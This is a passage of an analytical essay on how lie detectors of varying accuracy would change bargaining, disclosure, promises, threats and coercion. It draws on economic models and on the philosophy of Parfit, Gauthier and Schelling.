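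Some evidence suggests that full information can make bargaining worse. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of AI agents trading in simulated markets, tested double auctions, in which buyers and sellers all submit prices. It reports that, with every model tested, sellers asked for more above their costs under full disclosure than when they had only coarse information. With GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, the traders' realised gains fell from 98.9% to 91.0% of the maximum. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but more of the pairs failed to agree on a price. AI agents may not haggle as people do, but this result is a reason to doubt that two people who can read each other would split the difference.

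Larsen's figures also give a rough idea of how much money a one-sided detector could move. Buyers of dealers' cars gained an average of $822 to $845 per negotiation. If sellers could read buyers perfectly and set the price, buyers would lose all of that, while total surplus would rise by $422 to $1,139. The transfer would be about as large as the efficiency gain, so buyers would have good reason to oppose the detector even if it improved the market overall.

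### When silence gives the answer away

So far the man has had to answer. A right to stay silent would protect him only if unravelling did not set in.

Suppose four people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000. The cars look the same to buyers, but each seller can prove their car's value for free, and nobody can lie. If all four sellers stay silent, buyers will pay the average of $2,500. The owner of the $4,000 car does better by proving its value. The other three cars are worth $2,000 on average, so the owner of the $3,000 car proves its value too. That leaves an average of $1,500, so the owner of the $2,000 car does the same. Buyers then know that the last silent seller has the $1,000 car.

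Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this result in a 1981 paper. A near-perfect detector would make it apply much more widely, because people could prove what they believe by saying it. A seller who could truthfully say "I know of nothing wrong with this car" would do so, and buyers would suspect any seller who didn't.

The law professor Scott Peppet applied this argument to personal information in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). In one example, an insurance company offers drivers up to 25% off if they let it monitor their driving. Careful drivers accept first. As more people join, the company may begin to assume that those who refuse are dangerous, and charge them more. Peppet argues that giving people control over their own information does not solve this problem, because others can then ask them to hand it over. He quotes an executive whose company was installing eye scanners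 in the Mexican city of León: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you". The law could ban certain questions, disclosures or uses of the answers, but Peppet thinks such rules raise hard questions about paternalism.

Unravelling is far from inevitable. In *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?*, Cooper (2023) observes that companies readily advertise low prices but rarely advertise how they treat customers' data, even when they might compare well with their rivals. He lists several conditions for unravelling that may be missing: people must be able to make believable claims with little effort or expense, they must know more about the matter than their audience does, and the audience must care enough to respond. Companies' privacy practices differ from people's private thoughts, but much the same conditions apply to both.

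People may also stay silent because they don't know what their audience wants to hear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes a model in which firms with extreme information stay silent while those in the middle disclose. It cites research finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings. Similarly, a job applicant may not know whether an employer wants someone ambitious or someone who will stay in the same post for ten years. The employer would then find the applicant's silence harder to interpret.

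A good detector would remove some of these obstacles. It would make claims easier to support and more believable. It could also weaken the protection people get from staying silent, which is that they may simply not know the answer. Now, someone who has no idea what they would pay for a house cannot prove it, so people who do know can stay silent and be mistaken for people who don't. With a detector, someone who doesn't know could say so and pass the test, and anyone who still refused to answer would look more suspicious than before. If the detector were unreliable, that suspicion would be weaker and speakers might risk some lies, which would change the analysis considerably.

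### Choosing what to reveal

Unravelling leaves the owner of the $4,000 car better off because buyers then pay what it is worth. But if the man who wants the piano proves that he values it at exactly $600, the woman will charge him $600. He would gain nothing from the deal, so he has no reason to prove his exact value.

The buyer can still gain by revealing only a range that contains his value. In *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018) study a seller who names a take-it-or-leave-it price to a buyer who knows the seller's cost. The seller can check that the buyer's range is true, and a detector would be one way to do this.

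Suppose again that the woman's cost is $400, so she would ask $700 if she knew nothing about him. A man who values the piano at $600 could tell her truthfully that his value lies between $550 and $700. Her best price is then $550, because a higher price would lose too many buyers in that range. They trade, and she gains $150 and he gains $50, whereas without the disclosure neither would have gained anything.

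The full plan divides the values above $400 into ranges that shrink towards $400: $700 to $1,000, $550 to $700, $475 to $550 and so on. In each range, her best price is the lowest value, so every worthwhile sale goes through. Averaged over all her possible costs, his expected gain is $56 and hers is $111, each a third more than without any disclosure.

Someone who values the piano at $800 could stay silent. The woman would correctly infer that he is willing to pay $700, since anyone with a lower limit would have said so. But this costs him nothing, because she would have charged him $700 anyway.

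The result depends on who chooses the questions. Suppose the woman has no use for the piano and would accept any price above zero. Without a detector, she asks $500 and expects to gain $250, while he expects to gain $125. Now suppose a detector can check only one yes-or-no answer about the most he would pay. If he chooses the question and it is whether he would pay $500, she expects to gain $313 and he expects $156. If she chooses, her best question is whether he would pay $667. She then expects $333 and he expects $111, which is less than he would expect without a detector.

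If the seller can keep asking questions and the buyer must keep answering, he ends up with none of the surplus. Voluntary disclosure produces the same total surplus but leaves him a third of it. A buyer might therefore reasonably welcome a detector that checks only what he volunteers, but fear one that lets the seller question him.

Even when disclosure is voluntary, how much the buyer gains depends partly on whether sellers accept a vague answer as normal or treat it as an attempt to hide something. In the main model of Glode and colleagues, the buyer decides how he will disclose his value before he learns it. They also consider buyers who choose what to reveal after learning their value, and get similar results by ruling out certain seller beliefs as unreasonable. Suppose the woman instead took every vague answer to mean the highest value it allowed, and treated "between $550 and $700"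 as an admission that the man would pay $700. She would then charge $700, and a man who values the piano at $600 could get it only by proving his exact limit, at a price that leaves him no better off.

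## Communication models: when some lies are caught

A perfect detector would settle most questions of fact as soon as somebody answered them. Economists use separate models for detectors that catch only some lies. Most are sender-receiver games, in which a sender knows a fact and a receiver must act on what the sender says. The detector flags each lie with a probability that both parties know. Because the sender knows the fact, every false statement in these games is a lie.

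In some of these models, people lie more as detection improves. In one, improving the detector helps nobody until it is fairly good.

### A dealer who lies more

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) study a sender who wants the receiver to act regardless of the facts. Suppose a dealer has 100 old cars, of which 30 are sound, and only the dealer knows which. Buyers will take a car if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. With no other information, they would buy none, which would be the right decision for 70 of the 100 cars.

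Min and Ederer assume that the dealer can commit in advance to a rule about what to say, and that buyers know the rule. Without a detector, the dealer's best rule is to call all 30 sound cars sound, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the cars called sound are then sound, which is just enough for buyers, so the dealer sells 60 cars. Buyers are again right about 70 of the 100 cars, the 30 sound ones they buy and the 40 bad ones they leave, so they gain nothing by listening to the dealer.

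Suppose a detector catches half of all lies and never flags an honest statement. If the dealer kept to the old rule, only 15 bad cars would get past the detector, and buyers would be better off. But a claim that passes the test is now more believable, so the dealer can lie about 60 of the 70 bad cars and buyers will still trust the claims that pass. The detector catches 30 of those lies, so the dealer still sells 60 cars and buyers are still right about 70. The share of bad cars the dealer lies about has doubled, from 3/7 to 6/7, and nobody's payoff has changed.

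The dealer can keep this up only until he is lying about every bad car. If μ is the share of good cases and t is how probable a good case must be for the receiver to act, the threshold is 1 − μ(1 − t)/[t(1 − μ)]. Here μ is 0.3 and t is 0.5, so the threshold is 4/7, or about 57%. It is higher when buyers are harder to persuade, and would be about 79% if they wanted to be two-thirds sure that a car was sound.

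| Lies caught | Bad cars called sound (of 70) | Cars sold (of 100) | Cars buyers are right about (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 57% | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 75% | 67 | 50 | 80 |
| 99% | 70 | 31 | 99 |

Above the threshold, better detection helps buyers and hurts the dealer, but it does not make the dealer honest. At 75%, the dealer starts to lie about sound cars too, calling about 13 of the 30 unsound. If the detector flags one of these lies, the buyer learns that the car is sound and takes it. The buyer also takes the car if the detector flags nothing, because the dealer calls so few bad cars unsound that the car still has an even chance of being sound.

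It is hard to imagine a real dealer doing this, but the gain to buyers doesn't depend on it. Min and Ederer also consider a sender whose commitment binds only some of the time. At a 75% catch rate, a dealer whose rule binds less than about 95% of the time would call every car sound, and buyers would judge 82 or 83 cars correctly.

The result below the threshold needs some commitment, though perhaps less than one would think. When the detector catches half of all lies, the rule has to bind only one time in seven. With no commitment, buyers would not believe the dealer's claim that a car was sound, because the dealer would make it about every car. In the dealer's best equilibrium, the dealer calls the sound cars unsound and hopes the detector flags the lie, which would show buyers that the car is sound. Buyers then judge as many as 87 cars correctly as the catch rate approaches 57%. At 57%,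 they have just enough reason to believe an unflagged "sound", so the dealer goes back to saying it about every car, and the number they judge correctly drops to 70. A better detector can therefore make its owner worse off, although this example relies on people reasoning in a way that few car buyers would.

### Whether the liar has anything to lose

A dealer with a bad car has no reason to fear the detector, because the car goes unsold whether the dealer admits it is bad or is caught lying. Min and Ederer assume that being caught brings no other penalty, such as a fine, a lost customer or embarrassment. They acknowledge that an aversion to lying would largely work against their result.

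*Lies and Consequences*, by the economist Ivan Balbuzanov (2019), reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. According to the summary in Sadakane and Tam's *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (2022), the sender can be completely honest in equilibrium if the sender's and receiver's interests are close enough and the probability of detection is intermediate.

Suppose a surveyor tells a client that a repair will take eleven weeks when it will take ten. The client wants to allow exactly the right time, and the surveyor wants one week more. If the detector misses the lie, the surveyor gains a week. If it flags the lie, the client knows that eleven is wrong but not what the right number is, and may choose one that is bad for both of them. Risking that outcome for one extra week discourages the lie. A very high catch rate might weaken this deterrent, because a surveyor who liked the client's response to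 a flag could lie in order to get it.

Balbuzanov's model differs from Min and Ederer's in two main ways. His sender partly shares the receiver's aims, and decides what to say after learning the fact, without committing to a rule. A 2018 model by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas helps to show which difference matters, because its sender also cannot commit but always wants the receiver to think as highly of them as possible. As Sadakane and Tam describe it, senders with good or middling news tell the truth, and those with bad news pretend that it is very good. Those with middling news don't exaggerate because, if the detector caught them, the receiver would take them for the worst kind of sender.

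Full honesty therefore seems to need some shared interest, but partial honesty can arise without it if people have something to lose when they are caught lying. Bargainers often do, since both sides usually want a deal of some kind. A kidnapper and a prisoner may have nothing comparable to lose, and a prisoner who expects to die if he tells the truth has a strong reason to lie.

### Bluffing games

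In a bluff, a speaker may want the listener to guess wrong. *Detection Biases in Bluffing* (Holm, 2004) models this with a sender who sees which of two equally likely events has happened and makes a true or false statement about which one it was. The receiver wins by correctly guessing whether the statement is true. Otherwise the sender wins. A detector catches a share π of lies and never flags an honest statement.

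In equilibrium the sender lies with probability 1/(2 − π), where π is the probability that the detector catches a lie. The sender therefore lies half the time without a detector, two-thirds of the time if it catches half of all lies, and 80% of the time if it catches three-quarters. Lying increases because the receiver becomes more inclined to believe statements that the detector has not flagged. A sender who tells the truth wins only if the receiver doubts the statement, so telling the truth wins less often than it would without a detector.

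Although a better detector can lead to more lying, the receiver still gains from every improvement. The probability of a correct guess is also 1/(2 − π), so it rises from 50% to 80% with the detector that catches three-quarters of lies.

Holm points out that the detector doesn't have to exist if the sender believes in it. He imagines a captured officer who knows which of two towns his army will attack. The captors convince the officer that they have an excellent lie detector and trust it. The model predicts that he will very probably lie, so they should defend the town he doesn't name. The plan would fail if the officer realized it was a trick, because he could then tell the truth and expect them not to believe him.

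The increase in lying also depends on the kinds of mistake the detector makes. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study a similar game in which the detector can produce false positives. If the two facts are equally likely and equally important, a detector that catches 70% of lies and flags 10% of honest statements leads the sender to lie 87.5% of the time. A detector that catches 90% of lies and flags 30% of honest statements leads the sender to tell the truth 87.5% of the time. Both detectors correctly classify 80% of an even mixture of lies and honest statements. Adjusting a detector to avoid false accusations may therefore encourage lying, and adjusting it to catch more liars may encourage honesty.

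The receiver is right 75% of the time with either of these detectors, and would be right 80% of the time with one that made the two kinds of mistake equally often. Pawlick and colleagues ran numerical tests, which suggest that balanced errors are generally best for the receiver. They also find that the receiver should ignore the detector if one of the two facts was very likely to begin with.

### Paying to check, and answering vaguely

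The models so far assume that the test is automatic and takes no time or money. If checking a statement does take time or money, a receiver will check only when the answer is likely to be worth it. Sadakane and Tam show how this changes what people say.

In an example adapted from their paper, cars have quality scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and a buyer pays the score he expects. Dealers whose cars score 50 or more say so, and dealers whose cars score below 25 falsely claim the same. Dealers with cars between 25 and 50 say only that the score is in that range. The buyer pays 37.5 for these cars and never checks the vague claim, because the cars are too similar for checking to be worthwhile.

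The buyer checks the higher claim 40% of the time. If he doesn't check it, he pays about 54, a price that allows for the chance that the dealer is lying. If he catches a lie, he assumes that the car is one of the worst and pays 12.5. A liar therefore gets 37.5 on average, which is no more than a dealer gets for the vague claim. Dealers with middling cars therefore have no reason to exaggerate.

In the equilibrium that is best for the buyer, the cost of checking cancels out the value of what he learns directly from the checks, so his whole gain comes from lies that are deterred because he might check. Sadakane and Tam also find that a lie detector can be better for the buyer than an inspection at the same price that reveals the car's true score. A dealer who exaggerates a middling car has little to fear from an inspection, because it would show that the car is middling. A lie detector would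 show only that the dealer lied, which leads the buyer to assume the worst about the car.

Vagueness gives less protection when honest people have no reason to be vague. In *Lie Detection* by Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), a suspect gives a judge either a precise or a vague account, and the judge can pay to check it. In the equilibrium where checking helps the judge, innocent suspects are always precise, so the judge convicts vague suspects without checking their accounts. Guilty suspects are sometimes vague and sometimes risk a precise lie.

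In this model, more reliable checks make the guilty lie less often, because a judge will use a reliable check even when few of the precise accounts are false. Once the penalty for being caught is high enough to deter some lies, raising it further makes the judge check less but doesn't change how often the guilty lie.

Vague answers can defeat even a perfect detector if the speaker can commit to them. Min and Ederer's dealer could say "this car may or may not be sound" about all 30 sound cars and 30 of the bad ones, and admit that the other 40 are bad. Every statement would be true, yet the dealer would still sell 60 cars and buyers would still be right about only 70. The dealer has to be committed to staying vague even when the truth would help, because otherwise unravelling would normally prevent this.

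Min and Ederer prove that a committed sender can make the detector useless when a fact can take three or more values, such as good, middling and bad. The sender needs no vague statements and instead uses falsehoods as a code. Buyers know the code, so a flag never changes what they should do. The code works much like inflated letters of recommendation, which deceive nobody because readers expect the inflation.

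People seem to move towards lies that are harder to expose. In the market experiment in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, participants who had a reputation to protect replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) shows that higher penalties for literal lies reduce exaggeration but can also make statements less informative, because words describe the facts imperfectly. For example, a job applicant who is better than her grades suggest may have no way to convey this except by exaggerating a little.

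### A 75% detector and a 99% detector

Detectors that score about 75% in controlled tests miss some lies and also flag some honest statements, and a negotiator who buys a "75% detector" will probably get one that does both. Suppose the detector is right 75% of the time about lies and honest statements alike, and the other side has to answer a yes-or-no question. If the negotiator believes every answer that passes and assumes the opposite of every answer that is flagged, she will be right 75% of the time, whatever strategy the other side uses, unless they have learned to fool the detector.

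How much that helps depends on what she knew before. If she had no idea whether the other side was bluffing, her accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, which could be worth a lot of money over many deals. A buyer facing the dealer with 30 sound cars would improve only from 70% to 75%. If only 20 of the cars were sound, he would do better to ignore the detector and buy nothing, since he would then be right 80% of the time. A cautious buyer who wants to be two-thirds sure might gain nothing even from a detector without false positives, because it would catch 75% of lies and he needs it to catch 79%.

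With a 99% detector, the same simple rule makes the negotiator right 99% of the time, even if the other side lies constantly, as the dealer does in the last row of the table. The other side's best defence is to avoid yes-or-no answers, but she will probably read that as bad news if they are free to choose whether to answer. A company could protect itself better by forbidding its negotiators to discuss their limits, provided it kept to the ban even when an honest answer would have won it the deal.

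## Decision theory: when promises and threats can be read

A promise or a threat concerns something the speaker has not yet done, whereas the dealer's claims concerned the existing condition of the cars. The listener therefore needs to know whether the speaker intends to carry it out, and whether they will still intend to when the time comes. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, often by imagining people who cannot hide their intentions. A good detector would bring real people closer to that condition.

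### Promises that must be believed

In Parfit's example, a driver leaves a man stranded in the desert because the driver can tell that the man won't pay him. The man might object that he could decide to pay, since that decision would get him home. Parfit replies that the man cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. To be rescued, he would have to become someone who keeps promises even at a loss, and the driver would have to be able to see that he had changed.

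Schelling's kidnapper has a harder problem, even if a detector confirms that his prisoner's promise of silence is sincere. The prisoner has every reason to mean it while he is tied up, and good reasons to change his mind once he is safe. The kidnapper therefore needs to know whether the prisoner is the sort of person who keeps such promises, as well as what he now intends.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit you more. His later paper *Assure and Threaten* (1994) explains the idea with a story adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week after that. Both would do better harvesting the two fields together than working alone. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by helping once his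 own crops are in. The neighbour knows this and refuses to help, so each works alone.

Gauthier supposes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will persuade the neighbour to help. The farmer can't give one while he believes he will have better reason to break it than to keep it. If rational people always choose the act that is best for them at that moment, a rational farmer harvests alone. Gauthier thinks this account of rationality is wrong and that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. Giving and keeping the assurance is better for him than harvesting alone. Breaking it after the neighbour has helped would be better still, but the farmer can't sincerely promise to help while planning not to.

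An obvious reply is that the farmer should learn to lie. Parfit thought the most profitable disposition would be to seem trustworthy and break promises whenever it was safe. In a later essay, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, he adds that Gauthier's argument depends on people being unable to count on deceiving each other, a condition that a detector could create.

### How accurate the reading has to be

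Gauthier's argument does not require people to be perfectly transparent. Suppose some people are cooperators, who keep an agreement if they think the other person will too, and the rest are opportunists, who always break it. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3 to each person, no cooperation 1/3, and being exploited 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating.

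Let p be the chance that two cooperators recognise each other, and q the chance that a cooperator mistakes an opportunist for a cooperator and loses out. Everyone is assured a payoff of 1/3 without cooperating. If half the population are cooperators, a cooperator gains an extra 1/3 with probability p/2 and loses 1/3 with probability q/2. An opportunist gains an extra 2/3 with probability q/2. Cooperators therefore do better than opportunists if p/6 − q/6 > q/3, or p > 3q. More generally, if r is the share of cooperators, p/q must exceed (1 + r)/r with these payoffs.

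To get a rough idea of how good a detector would have to be, suppose both people must say whether they will keep the agreement, both see the results, and cooperators go ahead only if the detector passes both of them. Suppose also that the detector is equally accurate with cooperators and opportunists.

| Share of cooperators | p/q must exceed | Detector accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |
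| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 1% | 101 | 99% |

A detector about as accurate as those researchers have already built might therefore support some trust in a mostly cooperative population, but trust would be hard to sustain in a population of opportunists, even with a very good detector. The required accuracy also depends on the stakes. If being exploited were worth −1 instead of 0, a population with equal numbers of each type would need a detector more than 86% accurate.

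These figures overstate how well existing detectors would work on promises, because their accuracy has been measured mostly on statements about opinions and past events. Even a perfect detector would pass people who promise sincerely and later break their word, and these people count as opportunists here.

Getting cooperation started is also a problem. Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits only a single person joining a population that already follows fixed rules, not two rational people who are both deciding what sort of person to be. If nobody else is a cooperator, becoming one brings no benefit and some risk of exploitation. A detector could help existing cooperators find each other, but it would not create the first few.

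### Threats among transparent people

Being readable also helps people who make threats. Parfit calls a statement a threat only if carrying it out would hurt the speaker too, and calls the rest warnings. If everyone were transparent and never did what they believed would be worse for them, nobody could make a believable threat, because everyone could see that the speaker would back down.

Now suppose one person becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out their threats, even when doing so leaves them much worse off. If two people can earn $100 together and nothing apart, the threat-fulfiller can demand $99 and threaten not to work for less. The other person can see that the threat is real, and $1 is better than nothing. Parfit points out that threat-fulfillers could even threaten to destroy everybody, themselves included, unless the others became their slaves.

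A person can protect themselves from threats by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to them, whatever the cost. A threat-fulfiller who could see this would not threaten them, because the threat would fail and carrying it out would hurt both.

In Parfit's story "My Slavery", two transparent people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow up the island. By threatening to set it off, he forces the other to work for him. He has to leave the slave's life worth living, since otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in. Killing the master would not help the slave, because the bomb will explode unless the master regularly dials a secret number. The slave instead makes himself a threat-ignorer. This ends the slavery, because the master can see the change and no longer has a reason to threaten him.

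Then, by bad luck for both men, the master forgets for a moment that the former slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless the man gives him a coconut he has just picked. The former slave refuses, as he is now disposed to do, and the master sets off the bomb.

Threat-ignoring also gives no protection against warnings. In the robbery, shooting a child to force the owner to open the safe may be bad for the robber too, since it adds a murder to the theft and leaves him without the gold if the owner still refuses. A robber who could see that the owner would never give in would have little reason to do it. But killing the family so that they cannot describe his car may benefit the robber even if the owner would never give in.

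A detector has to be quite accurate before it makes severe threats worthwhile. Suppose that half of all people are threat-ignorers, and that a threat-fulfiller would gain $1,000 if the victim gave in but lose $10,000 by carrying out the threat if the victim refused. He asks people whether they would give in and threatens those the detector identifies as people who would. With a 75% accurate detector, a quarter of the people he threatens would refuse, and he would lose an average of $1,750 per threat. With a 99% accurate detector, he would gain an average of $890. He would break even at about 91% accuracy. A more accurate detector would therefore make threat-ignorers safer but put everyone else in more danger.

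### Whether to give up the coconut

Parfit thinks the slave was right to become a threat-ignorer but wrong to refuse the coconut, because refusing was disastrous for him and helped nobody. He thinks it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, as when the man takes a drug to make himself insane during the robbery.

Gauthier used to disagree. In a 1984 defence of nuclear deterrence, he argued that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, because the intention will probably prevent an attack, then it is rational to retaliate if the attack comes anyway. The underlying idea, which Darwall (1986) calls the Inheritance Principle in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, is that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that result from them. Gauthier accepted the principle's implication for the coconut case.

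By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about threats. He now proposed that a person should stick to a commitment only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never made any such commitment. The retiring farmer passes this test, because helping the neighbour still leaves him better off than harvesting alone. Threats usually fail it. Suppose two farmers share a lane, and one threatens to let it fall into disrepair unless the other keeps helping to maintain it. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer with a ruined lane, when he could have had a good one by doing all the work himself. A rational farmer would know in advance that he would not carry out the threat, so he could not sincerely make it.

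The new test also rules out some useful promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer who gets no help has a payoff of 5. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, an average of 6.4. The neighbour will help only in return for an unconditional promise. But the farmer knows that with bad luck, keeping the promise will leave him with less than 5, so under the new test he can't sincerely make it, and he loses a deal that was better on average.

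Gauthier gets around this by judging general policies as well as single promises and threats. A firm that retaliates against every price cut may lose money on one occasion and still be better off for having the policy. This reasoning would not justify what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one so destructive that the harm from carrying it out would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

Parfit raises a similar objection to another version of Gauthier's view, which says that people should act on a disposition if acquiring it made their lives go better as a whole. Suppose that being a threat-ignorer once saved the former slave's life. Now a rescue party has landed, and he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. The view seems to imply that he should refuse and die, because the disposition has done him more good than harm. This seems absurd, as Parfit says, because nothing the man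 does now can change the benefits he has already had.

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, the philosopher MacIntosh argues that even Gauthier's promises can't be relied on. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer's intention to help in return has already got him what he needed. His preferences haven't changed, so he now does better by forming a new intention and leaving for Florida. The neighbour can foresee this and so won't help in the first place. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

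His solution is for the farmer to change what he wants. If he comes to care more about keeping this promise than about an easy retirement, keeping it will be the best thing for him by his new standards. The same change would let people make sincere threats, including threats of nuclear retaliation. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person's desires would change in this way automatically, without drugs or hypnosis. But few people can start to want something just because wanting it would be useful, and it is worrying for a threat to depend on somebody really wanting a nuclear war.

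The dispute over whether it is rational to carry out a failed threat would affect what people could honestly say in front of a detector. A negotiator can honestly say she will carry out a failed threat if she accepts Gauthier's 1984 view, but not if she thinks doing so is foolish and expects to act sensibly. A robber or business rival may care only about what she will do, not which philosopher is right, so with good detectors her theory of rationality could be worth a lot of money even if it is mistaken.

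### The race to commit first

A person gains from being the only one who can make visible commitments, but there is much less to gain when everybody can. Parfit starts with a population of transparent people who never act against their own interests. The first to become a threat-fulfiller does extremely well. Threat-fulfilling becomes less useful as others learn to ignore threats, and useless once everyone does. But nobody can safely stop ignoring threats, because a few threat-fulfillers might remain.

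Parfit concludes that each person would probably do best to be trustworthy and to ignore threats. If everyone became trustworthy, everyone would gain, because people could make agreements that create something new. If everyone learned both to fulfil and to ignore threats, they might all end up worse off than before, since one mistake could be disastrous. Parfit sees one possible benefit in this, which is that weak people with sufficiently destructive weapons could deter strong people from exploiting them.

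The same problem appears in ordinary bargaining. In Schelling's house sale, the buyer and seller have a $5,000 surplus to divide. If the buyer commits first to paying no more than $16,000, or the seller commits first to accepting no less than $19,000, that person gets $4,000 and the other gets $1,000. If neither commits and they split the difference, each gains $2,500. If both commit, there is no sale.

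Suppose the buyer and seller must each decide whether to commit without knowing what the other will do. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each commits 60% of the time, so both commit and the sale collapses 36% of the time. Each expects to gain $1,600, which is $900 less than if neither had been able to commit. By making commitments easier to prove, a detector might therefore leave both worse off.

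Reliable detection could also prevent some of these collapses. If each party can question the other before committing, the slower one will learn that the other has already committed, and can give in. But this gives both a reason to commit before they know enough to choose a sensible figure. A buyer who rushes to set his limit at $16,000 will lose the house if the seller's true minimum is $16,500.

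People would also try to commit themselves to ignoring other people's commitments. In "My Slavery", the master could have announced at the start that he would carry out his threats even if the slave became a threat-ignorer. The slave would then have gained nothing by changing, provided that he heard the announcement before he changed. If he had changed first, the announcement would not have helped the master, and the island would have been in great danger.

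A lie detector that only one side can use doesn't always favour its owner. If only the seller can read the buyer, she can learn his limit, but he can also prove to her that he is committed to a final offer, which she cannot do in return. She may do better not to use it, or to have an agent with fixed instructions negotiate for her. Parfit argues that carrying out a small threat proves little at present, because people who would never carry out a large one might do it to look tough. He thinks that someone disposed to carry out threats should therefore welcome an infallible lie detector.

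If the detector makes a mistake, each side may think the other will give in. In a house sale this would mean a lost deal, but when a bomb is involved it could kill both sides. The argument that visible commitments prevent conflict therefore depends on a much more accurate detector than the argument that they help honest people trade.

### Intentions that change

The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a puzzle, which Gauthier retells, about the gap between intending to do something and doing it. A scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at judging intentions, so faking is unlikely to work. You only have to intend at midnight to drink the toxin, and you keep the money even if you don't drink it.

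By morning, the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. Kavka thought drinking it could not be rational. If you know this, and know you are rational, you will struggle to form the intention at midnight, however much you want the million dollars.

Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. He points out that, to get the money, most people would happily let someone strap them to a couch overnight with a tube in their mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. Making up your mind to drink it would get you the same money without the uncomfortable night. People who can do this end up richer than people who can't, and he sees no reason to call them irrational.

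The scholar is in effect a perfect lie detector, but he can read you only at midnight. You might fully intend to drink the toxin then, but wake up a millionaire and change your mind. Gauthier accepts that a person can give a sincere assurance and then fail to honour it, although they cannot plan to do both.

This matters most when the person relying on the promise has to act first. The driver in the desert could test the stranded man again when they reached his house, but by then the driver would already have given him the lift. A kidnapper who has released his prisoner cannot easily test him at all. A second test is useful only while the tester can still act on the result. People in a long-term contract could pay in instalments and repeat the test before each one. For a release or a rescue, they would still need a deposit, a hostage or some knowledge of the person's character.

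The intention behind a threat can change in the same way. A union leader may honestly intend to call a strike and then decide, on the morning of the strike, that a few cents an hour isn't worth it. An employer who gave in because the detector showed that the leader meant it would have given in to a threat that the leader would not have carried out.

### Believing what it pays to believe

Parfit argues that if no one could lie to others, people might benefit from believing that it is rational to keep promises and ignore threats whatever the consequences, even if this is false. He doubts that they could believe it just because it was in their interests. To deceive themselves, they might have to hire hypnotists, who would also have to make them forget the hypnosis, since people cannot easily hold a belief if they remember acquiring it for its benefits.

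Suppose a hypnotist convinces the house buyer that he will never pay more than $16,000. When the seller asks, the buyer says so and passes the test. If the hypnosis has changed what he will do, he has made a commitment, with the usual risk of losing the house. But it may have changed only what he expects to do. He may sincerely insist on $16,000, then agree to $18,000 when the seller gets up to leave. This works as well as a bluff, and no belief detector could catch it. The seller could ask whether the buyer had tried to change his own mind, but the buyer would honestly say no.

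Most people would not need a hypnotist to make them believe a promise they won't keep. Parfit observes that people who want to do something tend to deceive themselves about its effects, and they may be just as unreliable about their own future conduct. A borrower who badly wants a loan can easily convince himself that he will repay it. A more careful borrower, asked whether she is certain to repay, might have to say no. A lender who relies on the detector would lend to the first borrower, although the second may well be more likely to repay.

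## Models of coercion: when the victim cannot conceal

A person under threat is often safer if nobody can check what they say, unlike a careful borrower, who would like the lender to be able to check her word. When a robbery victim says "I have nothing more", the robber doesn't know whether this is true, and finding out takes time and risks arrest. If most people really have nothing more, he may do better to leave. Baliga and Ely (2016), in *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, cite Schelling's argument that the Mafia would find it hard to extort money from a criminal whose income it could not observe.

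### Hidden money

Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 each have $900 hidden, and a coercer doesn't know which 20. He can threaten anyone, and hurt them if necessary, until they hand over whatever they have. If doing this costs him $200 per person in time and risk, he leaves everybody alone, because he would collect an average of only $180 per person. With a perfect lie detector, he asks each person whether they have money hidden, threatens only the 20 who do, and makes $700 from each.

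When pressing costs only $100, a coercer without a detector presses all 100 people, while one with a detector presses only the same 20 as before. So a detector can protect people with no hidden money, but only from a coercer who would otherwise have pressed everyone. At either cost, the coercer gains from having a detector, and people with hidden money lose it unless, like Parfit's threat-ignorers, they can truthfully say that no threat would ever move them.

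A weak detector can be worse for people with nothing than a perfect one or none. Suppose a detector is right 75% of the time, both for people with money and for people without. It correctly flags 15 of the 20 people with money and wrongly flags 20 of the 80 without. If pressing someone costs $200, the coercer would press no one without the detector, but with it he presses all 35 flagged people because they yield $386 on average. At that cost, he could profit even from a detector that was right only 54% of the time, about as often as people are when they judge lies unaided. If pressing costs $100, the 75% detector instead spares 60 of the 80 people with nothing, along with five who have money.

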